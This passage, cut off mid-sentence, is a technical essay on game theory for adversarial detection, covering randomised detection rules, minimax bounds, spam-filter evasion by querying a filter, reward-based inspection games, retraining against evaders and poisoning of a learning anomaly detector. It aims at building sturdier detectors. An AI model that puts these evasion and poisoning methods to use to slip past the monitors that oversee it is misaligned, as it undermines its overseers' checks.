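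with $r_2 = r_1$. Flagging the fourth event is a bad purchase, because each percentage point costs eight points on the other events, so $r_4$ = 0. That leaves $r_1 + r_3 = 1$. The detector does best when both kinds of attack meet the same detection rate, which happens at about $r_1$ = 0.55 and $r_3$ = 0.45. The rule r = (0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0) catches about 36% of attacks, whichever Q the evader picks from the attack set.

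The customs inspector could guarantee only 0 with either fixed plan but a third by mixing them, and the detector benefits from mixing in much the same way. It could run this rule by choosing at random, for each input, between two deterministic rules that each have a false-alarm rate of 10% and guarantee no detection when used alone. With probability 0.55 it would use the rule that flags the first two events, and with probability 0.45 the rule that flags the third.

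When there is no evader and anomalies are uniformly distributed, this rule catches about 39% of them, compared with 50% for the low-density rule. That seems a modest loss for raising the worst-case detection rate from 0% to 36%.

The evader's equilibrium strategy combines the fourth event with the first, second or third, choosing among these three attacks with probabilities of about 0.275, 0.275 and 0.45. The average distribution is Q* = (0.18, 0.18, 0.36, 0.28). Each of the first three events is then about 3.6 times as common as in normal data, so flagging any of them raises the detection rate by about 3.6 times as much as the false-alarm rate. Flagging the fourth raises it by less. With a false-alarm budget of 0.10, the best detection rate is therefore 36%.

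Q* lies only about 0.90 bits from P, although each of its three components lies exactly 2 bits away. Averaging the components brings them closer to P because their differences from P partly cancel out. An operator who pooled a year of attack logs and measured their distance from normal data could therefore find 0.90 bits even if every individual attacker stayed at least 2 bits away.

Other operators, such as a passport authority, may have the opposite requirement: they must stop a given share of impostors and want as few false alarms as possible. El-Yaniv and Nisenson show that, under mild conditions, the two problems have the same optimal rules. In the four-event example, guaranteeing 50% detection instead of 36% requires a false-alarm rate of about 14%.

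### Simulations with fifty events

An example with four events is easy to compute but may not be typical. El-Yaniv and Nisenson computed the best deterministic and best randomised rules for distributions over 50 events, with δ = 0.05 and values of Λ up to 12.5 bits. For each Λ they generated 50 distributions with arbitrary probabilities, each with at least one event rare enough for the evader to meet the limit, and 50 bell curves, each cut into 50 bins.

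When Λ was small, neither the randomised nor the deterministic rules were of much use. As Λ grew, the randomised rules had clearly lower worst-case miss rates, until Λ was large enough for the deterministic rules to match them. The bell curves were harder. Their chart covers miss rates from about 40% to 100%, while the chart for arbitrary distributions goes down to zero. El-Yaniv and Nisenson report the same pattern for other numbers of events and other values of δ.

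These solutions are exact for a known P and use no data from real attackers. They support the claim that randomising helps over a wide middle range of Λ, but an operator can't use them to work out where in that range a real system lies.

### How far apart P and the attack set are

The linear program applies to one kind of attack set, but a more general result links the best guarantee to a distance. In this result, the detector has no limit on false alarms and instead maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A detector that flags at random scores zero, however often it flags.

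For a single known Q, the difference is $\sum_i r_i (q_i - p_i)$. The detector maximises it by flagging every event with $q_i > p_i$ and nothing else, and the result is the total variation distance between P and Q. Now let the evader choose Q from a set that is convex (closed under mixing) and compact (roughly, it includes its limits and does not run off to infinity). The minimax theorem allows the two players to swap the order of their choices:

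$$\max_r \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_i r_i (q_i - p_i) \;=\; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \max_r \sum_i r_i (q_i - p_i) \;=\; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) .$$

So the largest value of detection rate minus false-alarm rate that a rule can guarantee is the total variation distance from P to the nearest Q. Kraft published a theorem of this kind in 1955 and credited it to Lucien Le Cam. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) extends it to arbitrary sets of distributions on both sides, so the distribution of normal data may also be uncertain. If a set is not convex, the theorem uses its convex hull (the set with all mixtures added), since adding mixtures doesn't change any rule's worst case.

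The theorem explains an odd example that El-Yaniv and Nisenson report without fully explaining. They take sixteen events with probability 0.05 each and one with probability 0.20, and set Λ = 3 bits. For every δ they tried, the best rule their program finds is to flag everything with probability δ. At Λ = 3.2 bits other rules become optimal, but none does better than chance. At that limit, an evader can send one of the sixteen rare events 80% of the time and the common event 20% of the time, since this attack is exactly 3.2 bits from P. An even mixture of the sixteen possible attacks gives each rare event probability 0.05 and the common event 0.20, which is P, the distribution of normal traffic. The distance from P to the convex hull is therefore zero, and so is the advantage of any detector that judges one input at a time.

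The condition on limits matters most for continuous measurements. Suppose normal data are uniform between 0 and 1, and the evader can pick any one number in that range and send it every time. Any detector with a false-alarm rate below 100% accepts some number, so the evader sends that one. Without the limits, the formula wrongly gives perfect detection, because no finite mixture of single numbers overlaps with a uniform distribution and the total variation distance is therefore 1. Including the limits in the attack set corrects the formula, because ever finer mixtures of single numbers approach the uniform distribution and the distance becomes zero. Larsson and colleagues use a mirror image of this case to show how the older theorem fails.

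Total variation limits the detection rate a rule can guarantee at a fixed δ, but does not determine the best achievable rate. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) points out that the standard total-variation argument uses only the sum of the two error rates. In the four-event example at 2 bits, the nearest mixture is about (0.29, 0.29, 0.10, 0.33), at a distance of 0.47. The rule that attains this gap always flags the first two events and flags the third with probability 0.82, giving 65% detection and 18% false alarms. With false alarms held to 10%, the distance implies only that no rule can guarantee more than 57% detection. The linear program shows that the best guarantee is actually 36%.

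### Least favourable distributions

Statisticians reached the same structure without an opponent in mind. In 1965 Peter Huber studied tests between two distributions when a fraction of the data may be arbitrary outliers. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) survey the work that followed in *Minimax Robust Detection*. The central idea is the least favourable pair, which consists of the two distributions, one allowed under each hypothesis, that are hardest to tell apart. The minimax test is the Neyman–Pearson test between these two. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) says this turns a robust problem into a simple one, and notes that such pairs exist for Huber's outlier model and for sets defined by a total variation distance, but not for every problem.

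In El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game, P is known and only Q is uncertain, so the evader's equilibrium mixture Q* is the least favourable distribution. A designer can find the guarantee by finding the Q that is hardest to detect even for a detector that knows Q. *Testing composite hypotheses via convex duality* (2008) sets up the general problem in this form, fixing the false-alarm limit and then minimising the worst miss rate.

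Unlike Q*, Huber's pairs are least favourable at every threshold, so a designer can change δ without recomputing them. In the four-event example, the hardest mixture is (0.18, 0.18, 0.36, 0.28) when δ = 0.10, but (0.29, 0.29, 0.10, 0.33) when the detector is allowed 18% false alarms. This is expected, since Fauß and colleagues report that sets defined by KL divergence generally have no pair that is least favourable at every threshold.

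In Fauß and colleagues' examples, the most damaging outliers lie in the same range as the clean data, rather than at the extremes, and imitate what the other hypothesis would produce. An evader who sends the fourth event as often as the limit allows is using the same kind of imitation. The test stops working when too much of the data can be arbitrary. For two bell curves centred on −2 and 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 4, the hypotheses become indistinguishable once that share reaches about 28%.

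A detector may need to randomise when several events have the same likelihood ratio. Against Q*, the first three events have the same ratio of Q to P, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma does not determine how to divide the budget. Any division does equally well against Q*, but only the division into 0.55 and 0.45 leaves the evader no better attack. Fauß and colleagues describe a test in which a large share of observations has a likelihood ratio of exactly one. The false-alarm rate is about 12.5% or about 50.7%, depending on how the rule treats these ties, and only a randomised rule can reach the values in between.

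### Nobody knows Λ

The 36% guarantee assumes that the operator knows how close to normal the evader can get. El-Yaniv and Nisenson concede that a sample of normal data gives no information about this, but expect that something will be known in applications. In biometric authentication, for example, one could measure how much people differ and establish that at least 99.9% of the population lies at least 10 bits from any given user. A few recorded attacks might also be enough to estimate a bound.

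I would put little weight on the biometric figure if the intruder is skilled, because it describes people behaving as themselves. El-Yaniv and Nisenson say their limit suits an adversary who can't eavesdrop on the user. But the intruder they use to motivate the game does eavesdrop, and the measured gap may not hold at all against that intruder.

The four-event example shows how much an error in Λ can reduce detection. The table gives the worst-case detection rate, with δ = 0.10, for the low-density rule, the rule designed for 2 bits, and the best rule at each distance.

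| Closest the evader can get to P | Low-density rule | Rule designed for 2 bits | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 bits | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 bit | 0% | 23% | 24% |
| 2 bits | 0% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 bits | 0% | 43% | 45% |
| 3.4 bits | 80% | 49% | 80% |
| 4 bits | 95% | 53% | 95% |

The rule designed for 2 bits loses little if the evader can get within 1 bit, and it fails completely only when the evader can send the fourth event alone. The low-density rule is far more sensitive to errors in the assumed limit. An operator who believes the evader can get no lower than 3.4 bits would choose it and expect to catch 80% of attacks, but an evader who can get down to 3.3 bits sends only the third event and is never caught. The guarantee drops abruptly at 3.32 bits because the third event enters the attack set there.

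If the evader can't come closer than 4 bits, using an overly cautious rule designed for 2 bits lowers guaranteed detection by more than 40 percentage points. Fauß and colleagues describe the same dilemma for robust tests in general, where the detector has no robustness if the sets are too small and works badly under ordinary conditions if they are too large. They treat a strong dependence on randomisation as a warning that the sets may be too large. In the table, randomising matters up to 3 bits and is unnecessary from 3.4 bits on, so an operator whose guarantee depends entirely on random draws has reason to look for a better-founded limit on the evader. Knowing which events can do harm would often provide one.

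### Retries

The other objection is that a real evader can try again. Suppose each input gets a fresh random draw and the detector catches 36% of attacks. After three independent tries, the evader has passed at least once with probability 1 − 0.36³, or about 95%, and has set off at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.64³, or about 74%.

Which of these numbers matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a flagged payment merely fails and the thief can submit another, one success is enough and the guarantee is nearly worthless. If the first alarm freezes the account, the thief gets through an average of about 1.8 payments before being caught. Randomised rejection therefore needs alarms to have consequences for the sender, and it works poorly where new identities are easy to obtain. A deterministic rule at 2 bits is no better in either case, because the evader passes it every time.

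An evader can still exploit a rule that is drawn once and kept. Suppose the operator draws one of the two deterministic rules at the start of the day. An evader who sends the first event and is flagged then knows that the third event is safe, and is certain to pass on the second try. Drawing again for each attempt at least keeps every attempt at risk of being flagged.

Retries also give the detector more evidence. El-Yaniv and Nisenson analyse a game in which the detector must decide after each input. They call this setting very difficult and expect better results when several observations come from the same source. The reason, according to Fauß and colleagues, is that if one error rate is held fixed, the other falls exponentially as the number of independent observations grows.

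Judging a sender's inputs even three at a time makes a difference in the four-event example. The detector flags a group if none of the three inputs is the fourth event, and flags it with probability 0.96 if exactly one is. It flags a normal sender 10% of the time. An evader whose inputs each come independently from a distribution at least 2 bits from P must use the first three events at least 65% of the time, and the detector catches at least 70% of such groups. Applying the single-input rule three times catches slightly more, 74%, but it also flags 27% of normal senders at least once. The grouped rule decides only after the third input, so it is better suited to detecting slow data theft than a single large payment. An evader who can spread the inputs over three accounts avoids it.

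## Evaders with costs and aims of their own

An evader who spreads a theft over three accounts to escape a rule that judges inputs in groups has to open and run all three. The games described so far leave out this extra work. They also assume that the evader wants only to get inputs past the detector, regardless of what those inputs then achieve. In the four-event example, such an evader might send only the fourth event, even though a thief may gain nothing from it.

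Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, report that Michael Brückner and colleagues found the zero-sum assumption overly pessimistic, since the detector's loss need not equal the evader's gain. A model can also leave out what an attack costs and earns the evader. Correcting that omission makes a large difference even in games that remain zero-sum.

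### What a disguise costs

Dalvi and colleagues (2004) model spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier, scores each word by the logarithm of how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, and flags a message if its total score exceeds a threshold. The spammer starts from the message they would like to send. Each change to it has a cost, and delivery is worth a fixed amount. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than delivery is worth.

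The filter's designer can then work out the spammer's reply in advance. Let Q be the distribution of undisguised spam and A(x) the message the spammer sends in place of x. Legitimate senders change nothing, so P stays as it was, and the distribution of spam becomes

$$Q_A(y) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=y} Q(x) .$$

The new filter compares P(y) with this sum. A harmless-looking message now counts as suspicious if many spam messages would have ended up looking like it.

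Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A delivered spam message was worth 20 units. In one version the spammer could add words at one unit each, in another the price depended on the number of characters added, and in the third the spammer could only replace words by synonyms. These are the numbers of spam messages missed when the designer counts a false alarm as ten times as bad as a miss:

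| Spammer's options | No disguise | Disguise, original filter | Disguise, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add words | 94 | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, priced by length | 94 | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words by synonyms | 94 | 408 | 164 |

The original filter missed every spam message once the spammer could add 20 words, and the new filter reversed almost all of that loss. The new filter also raised zero or one false alarms, compared with two for the original. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so a message that looks like plain spam is now more likely to be legitimate.

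A spammer who foresees the new filter can exploit this inference. The formula sets Q_A to zero for any message the spammer would have disguised, so the new filter accepts that message if it is sent undisguised. The 93 misses were counted against one predicted move, and the prediction assumes the spammer thinks the filter's designer is unaware of any opponent. Dalvi and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium if every change either costs one unit or is impossible. They leave the general case open and doubt that real opponents would play an equilibrium.

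### What the evader has to find out

Their spammer also knows every score in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call this assumption unrealistic and ask how much an evader can achieve by submitting inputs and seeing only whether the filter flags them. Their evader starts with one flagged input, one accepted input and a known cost for each change. The filter is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, as naive Bayes does.

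If the features are numbers, the evader can find a successful disguise whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word occurs, and all changes cost the same, the evader can find a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum. In the yes-or-no case, determining whether a given feature affects the verdict can be very hard, but the evader can find a low-cost disguise without learning the whole filter.

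Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. An evader using the 1,000 most common English words needed a median of 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against a second linear filter. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000. More than half of the disguises had a cost at most 17% above the minimum, and none was more than 50% above it. These figures exclude the runs in which the evader never found a starting point, which made up 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second.

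Sending 10,000 test messages is conspicuous, so an operator can make the attack harder by restricting test accounts. But Lowd and Meek chose a method that was easy to analyse, and they say that domain knowledge considerably reduces the number of messages needed. NIST likewise gives a figure of under 1,000 queries for recent techniques.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, go beyond linear filters. They prove that if a designer can efficiently learn a good rule from some class, an evader who knows the class and has enough example inputs can efficiently learn a close copy from the rule's outputs. Randomising makes the copy slightly less accurate. If the designer chooses with equal probability between two classifiers that disagree on 10% of inputs, even the best copy is wrong about 5% of the time.

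They then ask how often the designer should use each of the two classifiers. In a targeted attack, the evader picks an input that is certain to fool one classifier and also fools the other unless the two disagree on it, which has a 10% chance of happening. If the designer uses the first classifier with probability p, an attack aimed at it succeeds with probability p + 0.9(1 − p), and an attack aimed at the second succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1p. The higher of these two probabilities is lowest at p = 1/2, regardless of how accurate each classifier is, and the attack still succeeds 95% of the time.

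More accurate classifiers make this worse, because two classifiers that are nearly always right nearly always agree. If each is wrong on 2% of inputs, they disagree on at most 4%, and a targeted attack succeeds at least 98% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li take this as a sign that considering only targeted attacks is too narrow, not as a reason to use worse classifiers. Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, the designer in their model should usually use only the more accurate classifier.

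### A game with rewards

A detector gains little from mixing two classifiers that were fixed in advance. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) instead start from all possible classifiers and derive the ones the detector should use from the evader's rewards.

A share a of senders are evaders, and the rest send inputs drawn from P. Input x earns the evader a reward R(x), and being flagged costs c. Against a rejection rule r, the evader's expected payoff is

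$$U_E(x, r) = R(x) - c\, r(x) .$$

The detector loses what the evader gains, and also pays f for each false alarm:

$$U_D(x, r) = -R(x) + c\, r(x) - \frac{1-a}{a}\, f \sum_{x'} P(x')\, r(x') .$$

The factor (1 − a)/a is the number of normal senders for each evader. If the evader's inputs follow Q, flagging x gains the detector cQ(x) and costs it ((1 − a)/a) f P(x). The detector should therefore flag x when Q(x)/P(x) exceeds

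$$k = \frac{1-a}{a}\cdot\frac{f}{c} .$$

This is Neyman and Pearson's rule again, with a threshold that comes from the costs instead of a false-alarm limit.

With n possible inputs there are 2ⁿ deterministic rules, but Dritsoula and colleagues show that the detector needs only n + 1 of them. Suppose normal users send each input at least occasionally. In equilibrium the detector never flags an input that the evader never sends, since that would only cause false alarms. If the evader sends two inputs with different rewards, both must be equally attractive, so the detector must flag the more rewarding one more often. The probability of being flagged therefore never falls as the reward rises. Any such rule is a mixture of thresholds, each of which flags all inputs whose reward is at least some amount. A classifier with a fixed shape, such as a straight boundary between two sets of features, will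 generally be wrong for this game however well its designer trains it.

### The four-event example with rewards

Suppose the four events, with P = (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80), earn an evader 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively. If a = 0.04, c = 4 and f = 1, there are 24 normal senders for each evader, and k = 24 × 1/4 = 6.

As in the inspection game, no pair of fixed choices is stable. The evader sends the first event until the detector flags it, then sends the second until the detector flags that one instead, and then returns to the first.

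To find the equilibrium, let V be the evader's maximum expected payoff. To hold the evader to V, the detector must flag each event x whose reward R(x) exceeds V with probability (R(x) − V)/c. Lowering V by one unit reduces the detector's loss to the evader by 1, but increases its loss from false alarms by k times the share of normal inputs with rewards above V. Between V = 3 and V = 2 that share is 0.05, so the increase is 0.3. It is 0.6 between 2 and 1, and 1.2 between 1 and 0. Because the last increase is greater than 1, the detector should stop at V = 1.

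| Event | Normal data, P | Reward | Probability of flagging | Evader's choice, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.05 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The evader expects a payoff of 1 from any of the first three events. The first two have a ratio Q/P of exactly 6, so the detector is indifferent about flagging them. The third has a ratio of 4 and is not worth flagging. The evader copies the proportions of normal use among the most rewarding events, a general pattern that Dritsoula and colleagues find. The detector can run its rule by mixing three thresholds, so that it flags nothing half the time, only the first event a quarter of the time, and the first two events a quarter of the time.

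The detector's payoff is −1.9, with 1 lost to the evader and 0.9 to false alarms. Any deterministic rule does worse if the evader knows it. The best such rule flags nothing and gives a payoff of −3.

The first two events are equally rare, yet the detector flags one of them twice as often, because rarity affects the flagging probabilities only through V. The rule is not very sensitive to the costs. It stays the same for any k between 5 and 10, which corresponds to a share of evaders between about 2.4% and 4.8%, so the operator needs only a rough estimate of that share. Dritsoula and colleagues find a similar pattern in a larger simulation, where the evader's payoff stays flat over ranges of the false-alarm cost and then jumps.

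As presented, the game is non-zero-sum, but it provably has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. The evader's actions do not affect the false-alarm term, so adding that term to the evader's payoff changes neither player's best choice. The improvement over the earlier games comes from counting rewards. The equivalence also means that the detector's rule is a minimax rule, which guarantees the detector a payoff of at least −1.9 even against an irrational evader.

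The evader in this game keeps the reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues think this fits a malicious app that earns money before the store removes it, but say it does not fit spam, which earns nothing if the filter blocks it. They also assume that every detection lowers the evader's payoff by the same fixed amount and raises the detector's by that amount. This assumption fails for tax audits, where the fine depends on the sum concealed.

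### Attacks that earn nothing if flagged, or hide in other traffic

Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, cover the case of spam. Their evader earns R(x) only if the input passes, and the detector has a false-alarm limit instead of a false-alarm cost. To hold the evader to V, the detector must flag x with probability

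$$r(x) = \max\{0,\ 1 - V/R(x)\} ,$$

and it chooses the lowest V that the limit allows. In the four-event example with δ = 0.10, this gives V ≈ 0.71 and flagging probabilities of about 76%, 65%, 29% and 0. Under the low-density rule, which flags the first two events, the evader sends the third and earns 1. Under the rule that flags everything with probability 10%, the evader sends the first and earns 2.7. That last rule is optimal if only detections count, and it lets the evader take almost four times as much as necessary. This game is zero-sum too.

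The formula requires the detector to observe x. Petrova and colleagues describe an intruder who uploads stolen files through a file-sharing account that the computer's owner also uses. The detector observes only the hourly total, which doesn't show how much was theft or what the theft was worth. They train a neural network that outputs a flagging probability for each observation. At each step, they search for the evader's best action against the current network, add normal traffic to it, and adjust the network to flag the result more often while holding false alarms near the limit.

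They tested this on 20,000 real queries to the system that translates internet names into addresses, which intruders can use to smuggle data out. The evader's reward was a rough measure of the data smuggled. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, the best action found against the trained network earned 58.75. Against four standard anomaly detectors, the best actions earned between 85.83 and 131. The comparison favours the network because it was the only detector trained against an evader with this reward. The search tried only 30,000 random candidates, so a real evader might do better against all five.

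### When announcing the rule helps

Brückner and Tobias Scheffer studied classifiers in two games, one in which both sides move simultaneously and a later one in which the designer moves first (a Stackelberg game). As Dritsoula and colleagues describe the simultaneous game, the detector must choose a classifier from a family of fixed form, such as logistic regression, and under certain conditions there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which neither side randomises.

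Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the two orders directly in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*. Their defender places sensors along the routes of a network, but the results about payoffs also apply to detectors. They prove that a defender who announces the best mixture does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, if an attacker who is indifferent between options chooses the one best for the defender. This is because the defender could always announce its Nash mixture. Every action the attacker uses in that equilibrium is a best response to this mixture, and at least one of them gives the defender its equilibrium payoff or more. If one side's payoff is always a fixed negative multiple of the other's, the two orders give the same result.

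As with the inspector's coin, the defender must still hide the result of the random draw. In one of their examples, two routes lead to two targets and the defender has one perfect sensor. The defender gets 1 for a detected attack and −1 for an undetected one, while the attacker gets −1 and 3 respectively. If the attacker sees the sensor, it takes the other route and the defender gets −1. If the attacker knows only that each route has the sensor half the time, it attacks both targets. One of the two attacks is detected, so the defender gets 0.

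The game with rewards shows when announcing the probabilities helps the detector. In its current form, the announcement changes nothing because the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one. Now suppose the first event does 10 units of harm to the operator but still earns the evader 3. In simultaneous play, neither side changes strategy. The extra harm is the same whether or not the detector flags the input, so the detector has no reason to flag more. The evader still sends the first event 30% of the time, and the detector's payoff falls from −1.9 to −4.0.

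A detector that moves first can raise the probability of flagging the first event slightly above 0.50. The evader then earns more from the second or third event and never sends the first. The detector's payoff returns to about −1.9, because a few extra false alarms are enough to deter the first event. Announcing the flagging probabilities helps in this way when some attacks hurt the operator far more than they benefit the evader. As in the inspection game, the evader has to believe the announcement. The operator also has to be right about what the evader wants.

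### Features that the detector ignores

An evader's costs also depend on which features the detector measures. Designers usually drop features that contribute little, because a classifier with fewer features is less likely to overfit. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, show that dropping features can help an evader. If a filter treats "money" as a sign of spam but ignores "cash", a spammer can swap the words without weakening the message. Lowd and Meek's cost function would count this swap as a departure from the spammer's ideal message. Li and Vorobeychik instead group features that serve the same purpose and assign a much lower cost to swaps within a group.

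Researchers trained four kinds of classifier on email, using between 5 and 1,000 features, and then let simulated spammers respond. The classifiers generally needed more features to reach their lowest error when spammers responded than when they didn't. The spammers could increase errors much more when they were allowed to make substitutions.

One remedy is to merge each group into a single feature, so that a swap within the group doesn't change what the filter measures. This often beat Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg classifiers on one email collection but did relatively poorly on another. The second remedy is their own Stackelberg game, in which the designer chooses a linear filter by anticipating the responses of about 100 typical spammers. It had lower error than an ordinary classifier and both versions of Brückner and Scheffer's method in every test, and it used more features when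 the spammers were stronger. But the tests used the same model of the spammer as the training did, and each spammer made at most 10 queries in the main comparison, whereas Lowd and Meek's evaders used thousands.

Adding a feature doesn't fix the problem permanently either. Dritsoula and colleagues simulate a detector that starts measuring how many of a user's connections fail. The detector gains the most while the evader doesn't know about the new feature, and it loses much of that gain once the evader finds out.

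### Payoffs are guesses

All these models require figures for how much the evader gains from an attack and loses by being caught. Dalvi and colleagues admit that neither side will know the other's figures, but expect that rough guesses will be possible. How much a wrong guess matters depends on what the operator uses it for.

Suppose being caught in the four-event example reduces the evader's payoff by only 2, while catching an evader is still worth 4 to the operator. The evader now prefers the first event, which has an expected payoff of 3 − 2 × 0.50 = 2. If each event harms the operator by exactly its reward to the evader, the detector's payoff is still −1.9, because the rule equalises the operator's losses over the first three events. But if the first event does 10 units of harm and the operator was counting on deterrence, the payoff drops from −1.9 to −8.9. The rule that gained most from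 moving first is also the one that loses most when the operator guesses wrong about the evader.

One response is to use a Bayesian game. Dasgupta and Collins explain that the evader in such a game may be one of several types with different payoffs, and the designer knows only how likely each type is. Finding an equilibrium still requires assumptions about what each side believes about the other. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, does not look for an equilibrium. The operator assigns probabilities to the evader's rewards, costs and beliefs, and works out what the evader would do in each case. This gives a forecast of attacks for each rule under consideration, and the operator picks the rule with the highest expected payoff.

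In the example, the operator might be unsure whether being caught costs the evader 4 or 2. Raising the probability of flagging the first event from just over 0.50 to just over 0.75 deters both kinds of evader and gives the operator a payoff of about −2.2 in either case. That is 0.3 worse than before if the cost is 4, and 6.7 better if it is 2. The stricter rule therefore has the higher expected payoff if the operator thinks the probability that the cost is 2 is above about 4%.

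The operator also has to guess these probabilities, but a rough guess is enough because any value from 5% to 100% leads to the same choice between these two rules. By relying on a forecast, the operator gives up the worst-case guarantee. For example, an evader who loses only 1 by being caught was not in the forecast and sends the first event under either rule.

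## Repeated rounds: retraining, contaminated data and evidence from deployed systems

An operator who has misjudged the evader will eventually find attacks that got through, and can retrain on them. The evader can then change tactics again. Over many rounds, the result depends on how fast each side reacts, which past attacks the operator keeps, and whether the evader can tamper with the retraining data.

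### A race that never settles

In the four-event example, the false-alarm budget lets the operator flag either the first two events or the third. Suppose again that the evader can do harm with any of these three. If the operator repeatedly retrains on the latest attacks and picks the best deterministic rule against them, the evader can always switch to an event that the new rule accepts.

Detection is 100% after each of the operator's moves and 0% after each of the evader's, so the average depends only on how quickly each side responds. If the operator needs seven days to collect and label new attacks and the evader needs one day to notice that the old ones fail, the detector works one day in eight. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, call repeated relearning a weak solution because evasion is quick and labelling many new examples is expensive.

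A randomised rule does better without any retraining. If the operator flags the first two events half the time and the third event the other half, the evader has a 50% chance of being detected whichever of the three it sends. To match that by retraining, the operator would have to react as fast as the evader.

### Keeping every old move

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, finds such mixtures without listing every strategy in advance. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) describes the steps. Each player starts with a few strategies, and the algorithm finds the equilibrium of the small game limited to those strategies. Each player then searches all of its strategies for the best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture and adds it to the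 small game. The algorithm repeats this until neither player can improve.

Suppose the pool starts with one rule, which flags the first two events, and one attack, which sends the first. The evader's best response is to send the third event, and the operator's best response to that attack is to flag the third event. Both responses are added to the pool. Each of the two rules now catches exactly one of the two attacks, so in equilibrium both players choose between their two options with equal probability, and the detection rate is 50%. The algorithm then stops, because no other attack has a lower detection rate against the operator's mixture, and no other deterministic rule within the limit catches more of the evader's.

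The operator and evader made the same moves as in the cycle, but they chose each new move in response to a mixture of everything in the pool, so an old attack remained a threat after the evader had stopped using it. With finitely many strategies the algorithm always ends, because every round before the last adds a new one. It can end before adding them all, and in this run it never added the attack that sends the second event.

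In larger games, neither player can search all its strategies. Policy space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the search with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The trained program is only an approximate best response, and Eghtesad and colleagues point out that convergence to an equilibrium is guaranteed only when best responses are exact. If training misses the evader's best attack, the procedure can stop at a detection rate that a more capable evader would lower.

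### What retraining on evasions guarantees

Many operators retrain a single classifier without solving a game. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) prove what retraining can achieve if the operator simulates the evader's responses instead of waiting for them.

Their method needs a model of the evader that takes a classifier and a harmful input and returns the altered input the evader would send. The operator trains a classifier, runs every harmful training example through the model, adds any new results to the training data, and retrains on all of it. The loop stops when the model returns nothing new, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in the experiments.

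When the loop stops, every reply to the final classifier is already in the training data. The training loss therefore includes the loss on those replies, plus losses on the original harmful examples and on older evasions, which cannot be negative. Hence

$$\text{loss against the modelled evader} \;\le\; \text{training loss on the whole pool}.$$

The operator can get the right-hand side directly from the training run. It sets an upper limit on what the modelled evader can do with the harmful examples in the training set, but not with examples the operator has never seen.

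The limit may be too high to be useful. In the four-event example, the loop has nothing to add once the first three events are in the pool. The budget does not cover all three, so any deterministic rule misses at least one, and the evader passes every time. The inequality holds because the training loss also includes that miss. Retraining has stopped without finding the mixture that catches half the attacks.

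The proof also requires the operator to keep every attack in the training data. Li and Vorobeychik note that the guarantee disappears if the operator removes old evasions or gives them less weight to restore the original balance between harmful and normal examples. A bank that retrains only on last month's fraud therefore loses the guarantee and may enter the cycle described above.

The other condition is that the modelled evader finds the best evasion available. This is computationally hard for many classifiers, so Li and colleagues use a local search from several random starting points. For this search they prove a weaker bound, with an extra term that grows with the probability of missing the best evasion. In their tests this probability fell quickly as they added starting points. The model's assumptions about real evaders' costs may also be wrong, although the method tolerated several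 such errors in simulation.

The practical advantage of retraining is that it can handle thousands of features, while an earlier method that solves the designer's problem exactly could handle only 10 to 30. On a collection of company emails described by 30 yes-or-no features, retraining did nearly as well as the exact method.

### Detectors that learn from their own traffic

Operators also have to update their model of normal data, because customers and networks change. If the detector learns from live traffic, an attacker can send inputs solely to shift that model. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculate how far an attacker can shift a very simple detector, which averages its training data and flags any input more than a fixed radius from that average, or centroid. They assume the attacker knows the detector and its data, can add inputs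 but not change existing ones, and wants the detector to accept a particular harmful input that is currently outside the radius.

The detector learns only from inputs it accepts. An added input therefore lies at most one radius from the centre, and with n points in memory it moves the centre by at most about 1/n of a radius. If the detector never forgets, n keeps growing and each new point matters less, so i added points move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. If the detector has a fixed memory, the steps do not shrink and the shift can reach i/n radii. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the attacker needs roughly this many:

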